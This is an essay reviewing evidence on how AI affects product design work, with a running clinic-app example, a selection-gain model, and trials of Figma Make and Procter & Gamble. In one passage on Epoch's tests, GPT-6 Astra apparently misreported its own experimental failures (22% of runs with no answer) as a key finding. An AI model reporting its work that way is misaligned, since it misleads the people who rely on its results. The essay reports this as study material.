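At the time, Nielsen saw only "scattered, anecdotal evidence" on how well AI does UX design and user research. His forecasts for interviews and simulated users are therefore guesses, and he gives no error rates for either. He recommended involving human specialists at every stage of design and using AI only to speed them up. His essay on intent shows that by May 2026 he expected people to soon stop doing user research themselves.

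An AI interviewer could call every patient who missed an appointment, which no designer has time to do. If a patient says the line was busy, the AI can ask what she did next. But it learns only what patients think to mention. The clinic's designer also listened to calls at the reception desk, where she could notice problems that patients had stopped complaining about. A good comparison would assign human and AI interviewers to similar groups of patients and check whether both discovered that cancelling was the problem.

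A simulated user replaces the patient too. A designer might describe a 74-year-old patient with poor eyesight to a model and have the model try to cancel an appointment. Nielsen expects this to be the hardest kind of user research for AI. He thinks subtle behaviour that depends on the situation is hard to simulate because models lack the physical experience of moving through the world.

Using more simulated patients would not solve this problem. Suppose 60% of real patients misread the "Cancel" button but a model's simulated patients misread it only 10% of the time. With 1,000 simulated patients, the designer would probably get a result between 8% and 12%, which would look precise, and she would keep the label. Her test with five real patients gave a much rougher estimate, but it was enough to show that the label had to change.

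Nielsen is more optimistic about predicting which of two designs people will find attractive, because he thinks evolution largely determines such preferences. AUV-Bench gives some reason to doubt this. If professional designers agree only modestly about how good a page looks, there may be no single human preference for a model to learn. Models could still learn what most people like, and their scores already match the designers' average about as well as a single designer's scores might.

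Many companies settle such questions with an A/B test, in which they randomly show each real visitor one of two versions of a page and compare what visitors do. A model that could predict the winner would save weeks of waiting. But its accuracy would mean little without a baseline. If the old version wins 70 out of 100 tests, anyone can be right 70% of the time by always picking the old version. The model would also have to detect small differences. A change that raises the share of patients who manage to cancel from 60% to 62% could be worth making, but a model that is off by five points could easily predict a drop instead.

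### Deciding what to build

Good research still leaves a team with choices to make. The clinic's director wants more bookings and the receptionists want fewer calls. Patients want to cancel at the last minute, while doctors want enough notice to fill the empty slot. The engineers have time to build only one of these by spring. No screen can satisfy everyone, so someone has to decide whose problem comes first and what the others must put up with.

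Some indirect evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

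Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with earlier models that shows what this standard involves. Six models each had eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

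Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, meaning their work met about two thirds of the requirements Epoch would set for a human. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to replacing the staff. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

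Models met nearly all the requirements in Rusia and colleagues' test, but those requirements came from the brief. At Epoch, a model also had to work out from examples what the organisation would consider good. Fable 5.1 could study many examples of Epoch's style, but it made a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean and simple one. The designer had decided what to leave out, which no list of required items would have settled.

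GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A designer would make the same kind of mistake if her prototype crashed for one in five patients and she concluded that patients don't want to cancel online. Her team might then build the wrong thing because the research looked solid.

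These results apply only partly to product design. Product designers make things for people to operate, whereas Epoch's graphics are for people to read. None of the five areas is mainly about choosing between the demands of customers, managers and engineers. The models also had a single attempt with no feedback, so the test measures whether they can replace a person, not how well they would do with a designer directing them. However, the models were good at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement to define the work themselves, and this does apply to product design.

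AI systems are improving, though. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. AI is also getting better at paid freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* covers the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real projects, including graphic design, web apps and 3D models for physical products. The share of projects that the best AI system finished to a standard a paying client would accept rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. In those projects, however, the client had already decided what they wanted made.

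A direct test of deciding what to build would have to start earlier. Researchers could give models and experienced designers the same interview recordings, complaints, budget and conflicting requests, and have each write a brief. It would be hard to find out who was right, because a team normally builds only one of the options and nobody learns what the others would have achieved. The researchers would have to build several versions of the clinic's app, give them to similar clinics and count the missed appointments. Even then, the director would have to decide how many extra phone calls she would accept to prevent one missed appointment.

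## What it means for designers to steer rather than craft

Even if a model can meet nearly every requirement in a brief, someone still has to write the brief. Suppose the clinic's cancellation screen now works, and the director wants the app to offer each freed appointment to another patient. The designer leaves the crafting to a model. She writes the brief, supplies context and references, sets rules, chooses among versions, criticises them, and takes responsibility for what ships.

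### Steering one feature

In the brief, she writes that a freed appointment should go to someone who can come, that nobody should lose an existing appointment by accepting a new one, and that patients without smartphones should get a fair chance.

She attaches her interview notes for context. Several patients need two hours' warning because they depend on a relative to drive them. She also adds a screenshot of an airline's standby list as a reference because she finds it clear. Nielsen recommends keeping research, including users' own words, misconceptions and workarounds, in a form that AI agents can search. He expects collections that agents can't search to become obsolete.

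She puts lasting rules into the clinic's design system so she doesn't have to repeat them. One rule is that a single tap must never do anything a patient can't undo. Nielsen argues that a design system now has to specify when not to add a button, as well as which button to use. He calls assumptions that a team never writes down "intent debt", because every screen a model generates can repeat the omission. But a model may not follow a rule even when it is written down. Wen said in March 2026 that Claude did not always pick up Anthropic's own design system, so she pointed engineers to it in the code.

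The model returns ten versions. Some offer the appointment to every waiting patient at once, and others text one patient at a time. The designer chooses a version that gives each patient twenty minutes to answer, because offering the appointment to everyone at once would favour people who are always on their phones.

She then criticises it. The text message reads "Your appointment is ready", which could make a patient think her existing appointment has moved. The designer explains the problem instead of just supplying new words, so that the model can avoid it elsewhere. Wen does the same with engineers. She might tell them that a feature needs a button because not everybody realises they can type a request. They can then apply that principle without her. Nielsen expects software to take over checking screens against rules, but he wants people to keep asking whether a feature is worth having.

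Finally, she decides whether to release the feature. She might try it with fifty patients first. If one of them misses a treatment because of a confusing message, she has to explain it to the director. Anthropic can release an unfinished product as a "research preview" and fix it as feedback arrives, as Wen's team did with Claude Cowork, but a clinic has less room for mistakes.

A model could attempt most of this work too. It could draft the brief, search the notes, propose rules, rank the ten versions and criticise the winner. Whether designers keep these tasks depends partly on how much better they are at them than the model, and that difference is easiest to measure for choosing between versions.

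### How much a good chooser adds

Suppose the quality of the model's designs follows a normal distribution, so most are near the average and a few are much better or worse. The designer can't see their true quality, but her impressions of them correlate with it at *r*, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is no better than picking at random.

We can measure both quality and impressions in standard deviations above or below average. If a design's impression score is *s*, its expected quality is *r* × *s*, because an unreliable impression tells her only part of what she wants to know. She picks the design with the highest *s*. Her expected gain over taking a design at random is therefore

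expected gain = *r* × *E*(*n*)

where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten designs, *E*(*n*) is about 1.54.

The table compares a human with an *r* of 0.7 and a model with an *r* of 0.5. These values are illustrative.

| Designs to choose from | *E*(*n*) | Gain with human choosing | Gain with model choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
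| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 |

When choosing from ten designs, the human gains 1.08 standard deviations and the model 0.77. A design 1.08 standard deviations above average is better than about 86% of what the model makes, while one at 0.77 is better than about 78%. The human's judgement helps, but the model can make up for its weaker judgement by looking at more designs, gaining as much from forty as the human does from ten. At the 12 cents a screen that Rusia and colleagues recorded for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the thirty extra designs would cost $3.60.

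If the model's *r* rises to 0.7, the human's advantage disappears, though the human might still be useful as a second judge. Averaging their impressions raises *r* to about 0.81 and the gain from ten designs to 1.25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but adds nothing if they make the same mistakes. The gap may already be small in judging how web pages look, since the best models in AUV-Bench ranked pages about as well as a single professional might.

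Designers consider more options when AI makes them easier to produce. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes a field experiment in which 120 professional designers each made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area. Those with an image generator tried an average of 3.67 ideas, compared with 1.85 for those without. Both groups took only about one idea forward. In the model above, going from two designs to four would raise the human's gain from 0.39 to 0.72.

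The calculated gain from choosing is in standard deviations, so it is small if the model's ten designs are nearly the same, as they often are. It is also measured from the model's average, which depends on the brief. If patients' problem is cancelling but all ten designs help them book, even a perfect chooser will pick a booking app.

### Whether models lack what steering needs

People who think humans must steer usually argue that models lack context, that goals come from people, that humans have better taste, and that someone has to be accountable.

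The argument from context is partly right today. The clinic's designer sat in the waiting room and heard the phone calls, while the model has only the information someone has given it. A company can narrow this gap in the model's inputs by recording more, but extra information isn't always enough. Epoch AI gave models many examples of its style, and Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart. Some context will also remain unavailable because nobody writes it down, or because a clinic can't record its patients without their permission.

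The argument that a model has no stake in whether patients get their appointments supports having patients and the director set the goal. It doesn't show that they need a designer to pass the goal on to the model.

People often don't know what they want until someone helps them find out, and software can do some of this work. When Kim and colleagues showed people a budget as a pie chart, one participant wanted more detail inside each slice, another wanted a plain list, and a third thought the chart's proportions didn't matter. The team then built a system that asks questions, shows rough sketches and marks places where an alternative exists. In a study with twelve people, it helped them work out preferences they had not yet formed. Responses to its questions and hints varied more between people than between tasks, so a tool might learn how best to question a particular client.

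Adobe Design's *Taste over haste* claims that two designers with the same brief, AI and prompts will probably get "wildly different results". Such a difference wouldn't show that either designer has good taste, and some of it could be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A fair test would have each designer do the job several times and check whether judges who don't know who made each result consistently rate one designer's work higher.

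Wen has warned that designers may be holding on to taste too tightly. Lenny Rachitsky, who was interviewing Wen, added that a year or two earlier most people had doubted AI would get so good at programming, and that some of the best engineers no longer looked at the code it wrote. That progress is a good reason not to treat today's gap in design as permanent. It doesn't guarantee the same success in design, though, since programming has the advantage that a program can often check whether code works.

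Santone, who writes on Microsoft's design site, argues in *The naked designer* that a model can produce a thousand directions but can't care which one is right. Caring could make a designer test a label once more or refuse to ship a screen that confuses people. But the clinic's patients benefit from the extra test whatever the motive behind it, so a model's lack of feeling would make no difference to them if it reliably ran the test.

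### Being better and having the final say

The argument from accountability is the most durable of the four, because it doesn't depend on models being bad at design. When Wen made it, Rachitsky mentioned radiologists, who he thinks are useful mostly for signing off on decisions, because someone has to be liable if a decision is wrong. He added that this "isn't the best job in the world".

A person can be accountable for a choice without making it. A clinic's director is responsible for its accounts, though she doesn't add up the figures. She could also let a model choose every screen and still take the blame for a bad one. Accountability therefore requires someone who can be held responsible, but it doesn't determine how much of the steering that person does.

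Someone can believe that humans should have the final say without believing that they will steer better than models. But if models judge better, giving humans the final say lowers quality. Suppose a model's *r* reaches 0.7 and the designer's is 0.5. If the designer always chooses among ten versions herself, the clinic loses an average of 0.31 standard deviations of quality. The director might accept that loss when deciding which patients are first offered a freed appointment, since patients may reasonably want a person to answer for that decision, but probably not when setting the spacing between two buttons. People could therefore keep the final say over a few important decisions while models make most of the others.

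A final say can also become a formality. Rachitsky imagined an AI that presents the data, recommends an answer and asks the person to press "yes". That person needs time and skill to refuse sensibly. Imteyaz and colleagues argue that AI tools have made interfaces quick and cheap to produce, but that evaluating them is still slow and needs expertise. Someone who approves thirty screens a day may be accountable for all of them without having properly examined any.

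Polish makes this harder because, as Santone points out, a finished look used to be evidence that somebody competent had worked on a design. It means little now that anyone can get it in an afternoon. He also describes "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong and feel more confident afterwards. The clinic's designer would need to be most suspicious of the versions that looked most complete.

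### The limits of steering with words

A designer with excellent judgement still has to convey it to the model. Adobe Design's *You can't describe your way to great design* argues that words are a poor way to do this for visual work. The author, who has designed creative tools at Adobe for fifteen years, compares prompting to giving feedback to someone who isn't in the room.

A designer working on an image might lay a paper texture over a portrait, make the colours cooler, then copy a layer and fade it to 40%. She often doesn't know what she wants until she sees it, and when she edits the image directly, she sees each result in under a second. With prompts, she has to put the idea into words, wait for the result and then reword the prompt, and by then she may have lost the impulse. Pointing at a layer and typing an instruction makes clear which part she means, but she still has to describe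 the change.

Adobe sells software for direct editing, so it benefits if designers believe this. Creative directors have long steered human designers largely by talking to them, so words must work to some extent. But a director and a designer who have worked together for years share many references, and either can sketch an idea when words aren't enough.

The objection applies more to how a product looks than to how it behaves. Of the 332 changes people suggested to Kim and colleagues, 123 concerned behaviour, such as letting users enter their own numbers and see the result. Another 34 concerned whether something should be there at all. Both kinds of change are easy to request in a sentence, but it is harder to describe exactly how much heavier a headline should feel.

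Toolmakers can reduce the problem by offering other controls. Kim and colleagues describe systems that respond to a request and then add a slider or picker for the values they changed. If the clinic's designer asks for a calmer screen, she could then adjust the colour and spacing herself. Wen edits the code for small visual changes because she finds it annoying to ask Claude for something she can change directly. *Inkspire* (2025) describes a tool that designers steer by sketching.

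These controls address the objection by returning some of the crafting to the designer. Someone who drags a slider until the spacing looks right is making the design by hand, though with less effort than before. If visual work needs this kind of control, the designers who steer best will probably keep crafting the details that matter most to them.

Small decisions may matter even more for industrial designers. *A survey of generative AI adoption amongst industrial design experts*, presented in June 2026, draws on interviews with 20 people with 8 to more than 40 years' experience. It found that pressure for speed was driving rapid adoption, and that designers risked losing control of "micro-decisions" in key parts of the process. A designer who sketches a kettle has to decide how the handle meets the body and how much room to leave for a hand. If she asks a model for a finished picture, it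 comes with those details already settled, and she may not notice that there was anything to decide.

### How AI affects the search for ideas

*Inkspire* also tests whether showing AI images in rougher, lower-resolution forms can prompt new ideas. The aim is to avoid design fixation, which *FocusGen* defines as unconsciously sticking to a limited set of ideas. It affects both novices and experts. A fixated designer might choose well among ten versions of one idea but never think of a different idea.

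*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) tested this with 60 people who had some experience of visual design, many of them students. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as possible for a friendly chatbot, after seeing an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked unaided, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney V4, which was current in May 2023. A sketch's fixation score was the share of the 14 features that it repeated.

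The people with Midjourney copied more of the example than those who worked unaided. They also had fewer ideas, which were less varied and less original. They spent some of their 20 minutes writing prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* argues that in ordinary work designers now fixate on whatever the AI generates first, often without noticing that they have decided to accept it.

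*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* found a more favourable result for this early stage. Before running a field experiment, the team had 192 students, 84 of them design majors, make a poster for a rural Chinese county. Some had an image generator while looking for ideas, some while turning an idea into a finished poster, some at both stages and some at neither. Three professionals rated the work without knowing the purpose of the study. Early ideas produced with AI scored 76% higher for novelty than those produced without it, and design majors gained about as much as the other students.

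The two results may be consistent. The chatbot experiment counted only what people drew by hand, while the poster experiment rated what people and the generator produced together. A generator could show a designer more unusual pictures and still leave her with fewer ideas of her own.

The results were different when students turned the idea into a finished poster. Among those who first got the AI at this stage, students from other majors improved their posters more than they would have without it. Design majors took 57% longer, and their posters were not clearly more creative. The pattern was the same in the field experiment with 120 professionals, which used a newer generator, Midjourney V6.1. Professionals who first used AI at this stage took about 15 minutes longer than those without it and made about 16 changes instead of 13, but their work was not clearly more creative.

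The paper attributes this to the experts' attachment to familiar methods. Expert chess players, for example, often follow a well-known five-step win and miss an unfamiliar one that takes three. But the expert designers may also have seen more faults in the AI's pictures, or struggled because they couldn't edit those pictures as they could their own work. Professionals who had used AI from the start did not take significantly longer over the final stage. The delay may therefore come mainly from fitting AI output into a design already under way, and a designer who steers from the first brief could avoid that step.

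Experiments with design students suggest that AI can make the work feel easier without making the ideas more original. In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, Lin and Xie (2026) had 41 second-year product design students sketch ideas for chairs, first unaided and later with image search and with the AI system Doubao. The students found AI more supportive, but their ideas scored better with the traditional methods. Because they began unaided, they may have used up their easiest ideas before they tried AI. Also, 25 of them had never used AI for design ideas.

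Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, varied which method the 32 design students used first to avoid order effects. The students framed the problem better with AI but scored higher for innovation without it. This result fits poorly with the usual division of labour, in which the human frames the problem and the model supplies the ideas.

### Whether people can learn to judge without making

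The selection model takes a designer's *r* as given, but judgement has to be learned, and many designers think they learned theirs by crafting. Someone who has laid out a hundred forms knows where forms usually go wrong. If crafting teaches judgement and keeps it sharp, designers who stop crafting may gradually lose the skill that steering requires. If a designer's *r* fell from 0.7 to 0.5, her gain from choosing among ten versions would drop to 0.77, no better than that of the AI model she supervises.

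Interviews show that this worry is widespread, especially about beginners:

- In 2024, Li and colleagues interviewed 20 UX designers. Romero and colleagues summarise the result: experienced designers were confident in their originality and empathy and saw AI as an assistant, but there were concerns that novices would lose skills.
- Naqvi, He and Kaur (2025), in *Catalyst for Creativity or a Hollow Trend?*, interviewed 20 students and 8 professionals about image generators. The professionals worried about the loss of foundational skills, while first- and second-year students were keener on AI and wanted it in their courses early.
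- In workshops that *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) describes, junior UX designers feared that their basic "muscles" would weaken.
- *Changing Skills of Industrial Designers in the Age of GenAI*, a June 2026 literature review and study of six industrial designers, found a decline in "production awareness". A designer of kettles might, for example, know less about which shapes a factory can make.

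These studies record what people fear or have noticed, and none measured anyone's judgement before and after they used AI. Professionals may also overrate the training they had themselves.

Deciding what to delegate is also a skill. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, reports that some recruiters had stopped deliberately choosing which tasks to give to AI, and that some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of the job without it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper, argues that freelancers are especially vulnerable as their work shifts towards checking AI output, because they lack the mentors and support that employees have.

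The best experiments on how AI affects skill come from outside design. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the AI that guided students' learning largely removed the harm. It also covers a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The review cautions that these results don't establish lasting skill loss.

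In other trials, AI helped people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. A restricted version produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. The restricted tutor was safer in the mathematics trial, so limiting access does not reliably protect learning.

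These trials mostly tested people who were still learning, so they are weak evidence about an experienced designer who already has good judgement and stops practising. They also tested whether people could do a task themselves, which is different from recognising when someone else has done it well. In Tanner and Landay's study, novice designers picked the higher-rated website almost as often as experts did. People can apparently judge a page's looks fairly well without much experience of making pages, though they may still miss a "Cancel" button that patients will misread.

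Wen's career offers some support for staying close to the work. She managed 12 to 15 designers at Figma before taking a hands-on role at Anthropic, and she doubts she would otherwise have known how to guide a team through the changes in design. She thinks design managers may need a period of hands-on work before they manage. But she mostly had to learn to work with new tools, so her experience is stronger evidence that managers should use AI themselves than that they need to draw screens by hand.

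In *The Impact of AI Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, Mehta (2026) calls for studies that follow creative professionals over time. One such study could randomly assign beginners to spend a year either crafting screens themselves or steering a model. Both groups would then rank the same designs, whose quality the researchers had already measured with users. The difference in *r* between the groups would show how much crafting had taught the beginners who did it. A third group could steer while regularly watching people use the results. If that group judged designs as well as the crafters did, beginners could learn judgement from feedback and would need time with users more than practice drawing screens.

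## How much time AI saves designers and non-designers

Designers often say they use AI to save time, but few researchers had timed them on everyday work. Remy Stewart and three colleagues at Figma did so in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, a randomised trial of Figma Make published in September 2026.

### The Figma Make trial

An outside research firm, MeasuringU, recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers who worked on digital products. All had at least two years' experience in their job and opened Figma at least once a month. MeasuringU randomly assigned half of each group to use Figma Make and the other half to edit by hand in Figma's ordinary design software.

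Everyone attempted the same three changes to a social media app, in the same order. The first was to make a dark-mode version of a light screen, and the second was to add a "Help & Support" option to a settings menu. The third was to make a comment flyout, a panel that opens from the bottom of the screen when the user clicks "Comment".

For each task, participants received an editable starting design and a picture of the finished one. People with Figma Make had five minutes to read a short guide. They could send as many prompts as they liked and fix the result by hand. They sent about three prompts for each of the first two tasks and five for the flyout. A moderator stopped the timer only after checking that the design matched the picture.

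The table shows the difference Figma Make made. Times are in minutes and seconds, cover only people who finished the task, and are negative where the tool made people slower. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool had no effect.

| Task | Time designers saved | Time managers saved | Change in share of designers finishing | Change in share of managers finishing |
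| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark mode | −1:21 | 3:13 | −7.0 points | +8.6 points |
| Menu option | 1:10 | 4:34* | −10.9 points | +12.5 points |
| Comment flyout | 7:41* | 15:00* | +1.6 points | +38.1 points* |
| All three | 7:30* | 22:46* | −5.4 points (average) | +19.7 points* (average) |

Across both groups, the tool cut the total time by about 15 minutes, or 27%. The flyout took up more than half of the total time, and the tool helped most there. When Stewart's team weighted the three tasks equally, the saving was 20%.

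Figma Make saved product managers 35% of their time and designers 17%. The managers had more time to save because they were much slower without it. In one of the paper's models, a manager working by hand took 26 and a half minutes longer than a designer working by hand, and Figma Make saved the manager about 22 of those minutes. An experienced manager using it was therefore almost as fast as a designer working by hand.

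### Why the paper gives two answers for designers

The paper calls the designers' total saving of 7:30 "marginally significant" in its results section (p = 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05), but says in its introduction and discussion that designers had no statistically significant saving overall. Each statement matches a different model.

The first model estimates a separate effect for each job on each task, then adds up the minutes. By this estimate, designers lost 1:21 on dark mode but saved 1:10 on the menu and 7:41 on the flyout, for a total saving of 7:30. The second model estimates a single effect for each job across all three tasks, and the estimated saving for designers is only 3:03, or about 8%.

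The likely reason for the gap is that the models work with the logarithms of the times, so they compare percentages instead of minutes. With only one effect per job, an eight-minute task then counts as much as a 24-minute one. From the average times, designers with the tool were about 17% slower on dark mode, 13% faster on the menu and 26% faster on the flyout. The typical ratio of their times to those of designers without it is

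(1.17 × 0.87 × 0.74)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

This is a saving of about 9%, close to the second model's figure.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval around 7:30 runs from about one second to 15 minutes. The interval around 3:03 runs from about four minutes lost to ten minutes saved. It would be wrong to conclude from the first model that the tool reliably saves designers 17%, or from the second that it does nothing for them.

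The time saved also depends on the mix of tasks. If the estimates are accurate, a designer with ten dark-mode conversions and one flyout to make would lose about six minutes overall by using the tool, though the slowdown on dark mode could be due to chance.

Designers may have gained most on the flyout because it was the hardest task. But most of them had never used Figma Make before, and the flyout always came last, after they had practised on two other tasks. Because the order never varied, it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice.

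### What the clock left out

Counting only the people who finished can distort the estimated time savings. About 56% of managers finished the flyout overall, and Figma Make raised the share by 38 points, so roughly 37% finished by hand and 75% with the tool. The managers who could finish by hand were probably the more skilled ones.

Suppose that three managers in ten can make the flyout by hand, in 30 minutes. With the tool, those three need 15 minutes, and four others now finish in 25. The average among those who finish with the tool is about 21 minutes, which looks like a saving of nine minutes, even though each of the first three saved 15. The trial may therefore understate how much Figma Make helped managers. It could overstate how much the tool helped designers, because slightly fewer of them finished the two easy tasks with it. If the ones who got stuck were slow, leaving them out of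 the average makes the tool look faster.

The target was a picture, so nobody had to decide what to make. At the clinic, a task like this would start only after the designer had settled on a cancellation screen. The results include the time spent on prompts and repairs, but not the time spent writing a brief, choosing between versions or getting the director's approval.

Participants rated their own work. Of those with Figma Make, 20% said their designs were much better than they could have made in Figma outside the study, compared with 2% of those without it. This difference came from the managers, and the designers' ratings did not clearly differ between the two groups. The moderators made sure each finished design looked right, but no expert judged whether it was accessible or followed a design system properly. Stewart's team recommends that experts rate both in future trials.

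Figma sells the tool, and its staff chose the tasks, wrote the moderators' instructions and analysed the results. An outside firm ran the sessions, which reduces the risk of bias. A company promoting its product would also not invent a weak result for its core customers, who in Figma's case are professional designers.

The tool sometimes failed to display its output or needed extra prompts before it produced an editable design. These failures slowed people down, so a more reliable version might save more time.

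Even the larger estimate for designers implies a modest saving over a week. If a designer spends 16 of her 40 hours editing screens, a 17% saving on that work would free about 2.7 hours, and an 8% saving about 1.3. Reviewing a few more prototypes from colleagues could use up all of that time. A manager's 23 minutes are a saving only if he would otherwise have done the work himself. If he would have asked a designer, using the tool saves her time but takes up his.

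### When outsiders judge the quality

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a much larger field experiment in which independent experts scored the work, though it covered ideas for physical consumer goods. In mid-2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. In half the conditions, participants had an AI tool built on GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it.

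Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it was made, and most proposals had several scores. The table compares the results with those of people who worked alone without AI. Quality is in standard deviations.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
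| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, which could save a company more than any reduction in the time spent on each proposal. Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely to produce a top proposal than people working alone without it.

Individuals with AI also spent 12% to 16% less time on the work, according to IADS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the research.

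Experts may have given some proposals higher quality scores simply because they were longer and more detailed. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, and many took more than three quarters of their sentences from the AI. The proposals were also early concepts, so nobody tested whether a factory could make the products or whether customers would buy them.

Unlike in the Figma trial, less experienced people did not clearly gain more from AI. Working alone with AI improved quality by 0.32 for people who rarely developed new products and by 0.43 for those who did so regularly, a difference well within the margin of error. With AI, the less experienced people did about as well as experienced teams without it. But experienced people improved too, so AI didn't close the gap between the two groups.

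These results are consistent if the benefit to experts depends on the kind of task. In the Figma trial, everyone had to produce the same picture, so designers who already knew how had little to gain. The Procter & Gamble task had no fixed target, so even experienced people could come up with something better. AI can also slow experts down, as it did the professionals in the advertising experiment who first got an image generator at the finishing stage.

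*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another experiment, by Ju and Aral, in which people designed advertisements for a think tank, working either with another person or with AI. Real customers clicked on the advertisements from both kinds of team at similar rates. Click-through rate is a narrow measure of quality, but a polished proposal doesn't raise it the way it might raise an expert's score.

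### Better ideas and worse choices

The Procter & Gamble participants wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Teams without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. A random pick would find the best idea 20% of the time. AI improved the ideas enough that the chosen ones were still better on average, but worse selection reduced the benefit.

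*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have overpraised people's first ideas, or that people may have understood ideas less deeply when AI helped develop them. Either effect could lead designers who expect to direct AI's work to make worse choices.

When a team brings in AI may matter too. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) models a team that generates ideas, keeps the best and develops them. In the model, the team's ideas and the AI's are equally good on average. If the AI contributes early, the team has more ideas to choose from. Ideas it adds during selection skip the screening, and they can look ready to use because they are already written out.

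For example, suppose the clinic's team has ten ideas and keeps the best two. If quality follows a normal distribution, those two will average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the AI adds ten more before the team chooses, the best two of twenty will average about 1.64. But if the team keeps its original two and accepts two unscreened ones from the AI, the four will average only about 0.64. After the team has chosen, AI can still help by developing the ideas the team kept.

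A manager who likes to see many proposals might not notice the drop. In the model, an evaluator can add a fixed credit for each proposal to the average quality. Any credit above about 0.32 would make the four mixed proposals in the clinic example look better than the two good ones, so a team could appear more productive with AI while its work got worse.

### Experiments with a fixed deadline

Several studies gave students a fixed amount of time and compared what they produced. In Lin and Xie's chair-design experiment, students sketched for ten minutes with AI and ten minutes without it. They averaged 2.2 ideas with AI and about three without, so each idea took longer with AI. Three experts who didn't know which method produced each sketch also rated the AI-assisted ones as less varied. Writing prompts and waiting for images take up much of a ten-minute session, so the gap in the number of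 ideas might shrink on a longer job.

Lin gave students an hour to design a temple-inspired product for young people in Taiwan with AI, and an hour to do so without it. Experts then rated the final concepts on form, material, colour, pattern and style, and found no clear differences between the two sets. The raters could often guess which concepts were made with AI, because those had generated pictures and the others had handwritten notes. This might have biased the scores in either direction.

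Students who used AI did better over a whole course. In *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool for Developing Creative Intelligence*, students completed 24 visual design projects by the same deadline. Six experts scored the anonymised projects, which averaged 86.6 in the AI group and 79.9 in the other. The experts settled disagreements by discussion, so their scores were not independent. AI was also part of the teaching, so better instruction could explain some of the gain.

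### Whether people notice how much time they save

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own projects. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but they believed it had cut their time by about 20%. AI coding tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust time savings that nobody has measured.

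One possible explanation is that people confuse effort with time. Typing a request and waiting is easier than drawing, even when it takes longer. Lin and Xie's students rated AI the easiest method, although they produced fewer ideas with it. Yet only 6 of the 41 preferred it, while 27 preferred to work unaided.

In the Figma trial, people's impressions were closer to their measured times. Managers with Figma Make finished faster and found the tasks easier, while designers with it reported no clear difference in ease. Participants did not estimate the minutes they saved, so the trial can't show whether designers would make the programmers' mistake. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI underrated their work. Their proposals scored higher, but they were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top 10%.

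Many claims about how much time AI saves designers are based only on impressions. In *AIdeation* (2025), 16 professionals who design imaginary environments compared an AI system with their usual way of working. They found it more efficient for generating diverse ideas, with comparable quality. Eight other professionals at four studios then used it on paid projects for a week, and three of the studios reported better efficiency and quality. Their opinions are useful because they are experienced and were doing real work, but after only a week, the system's novelty may still have influenced them.

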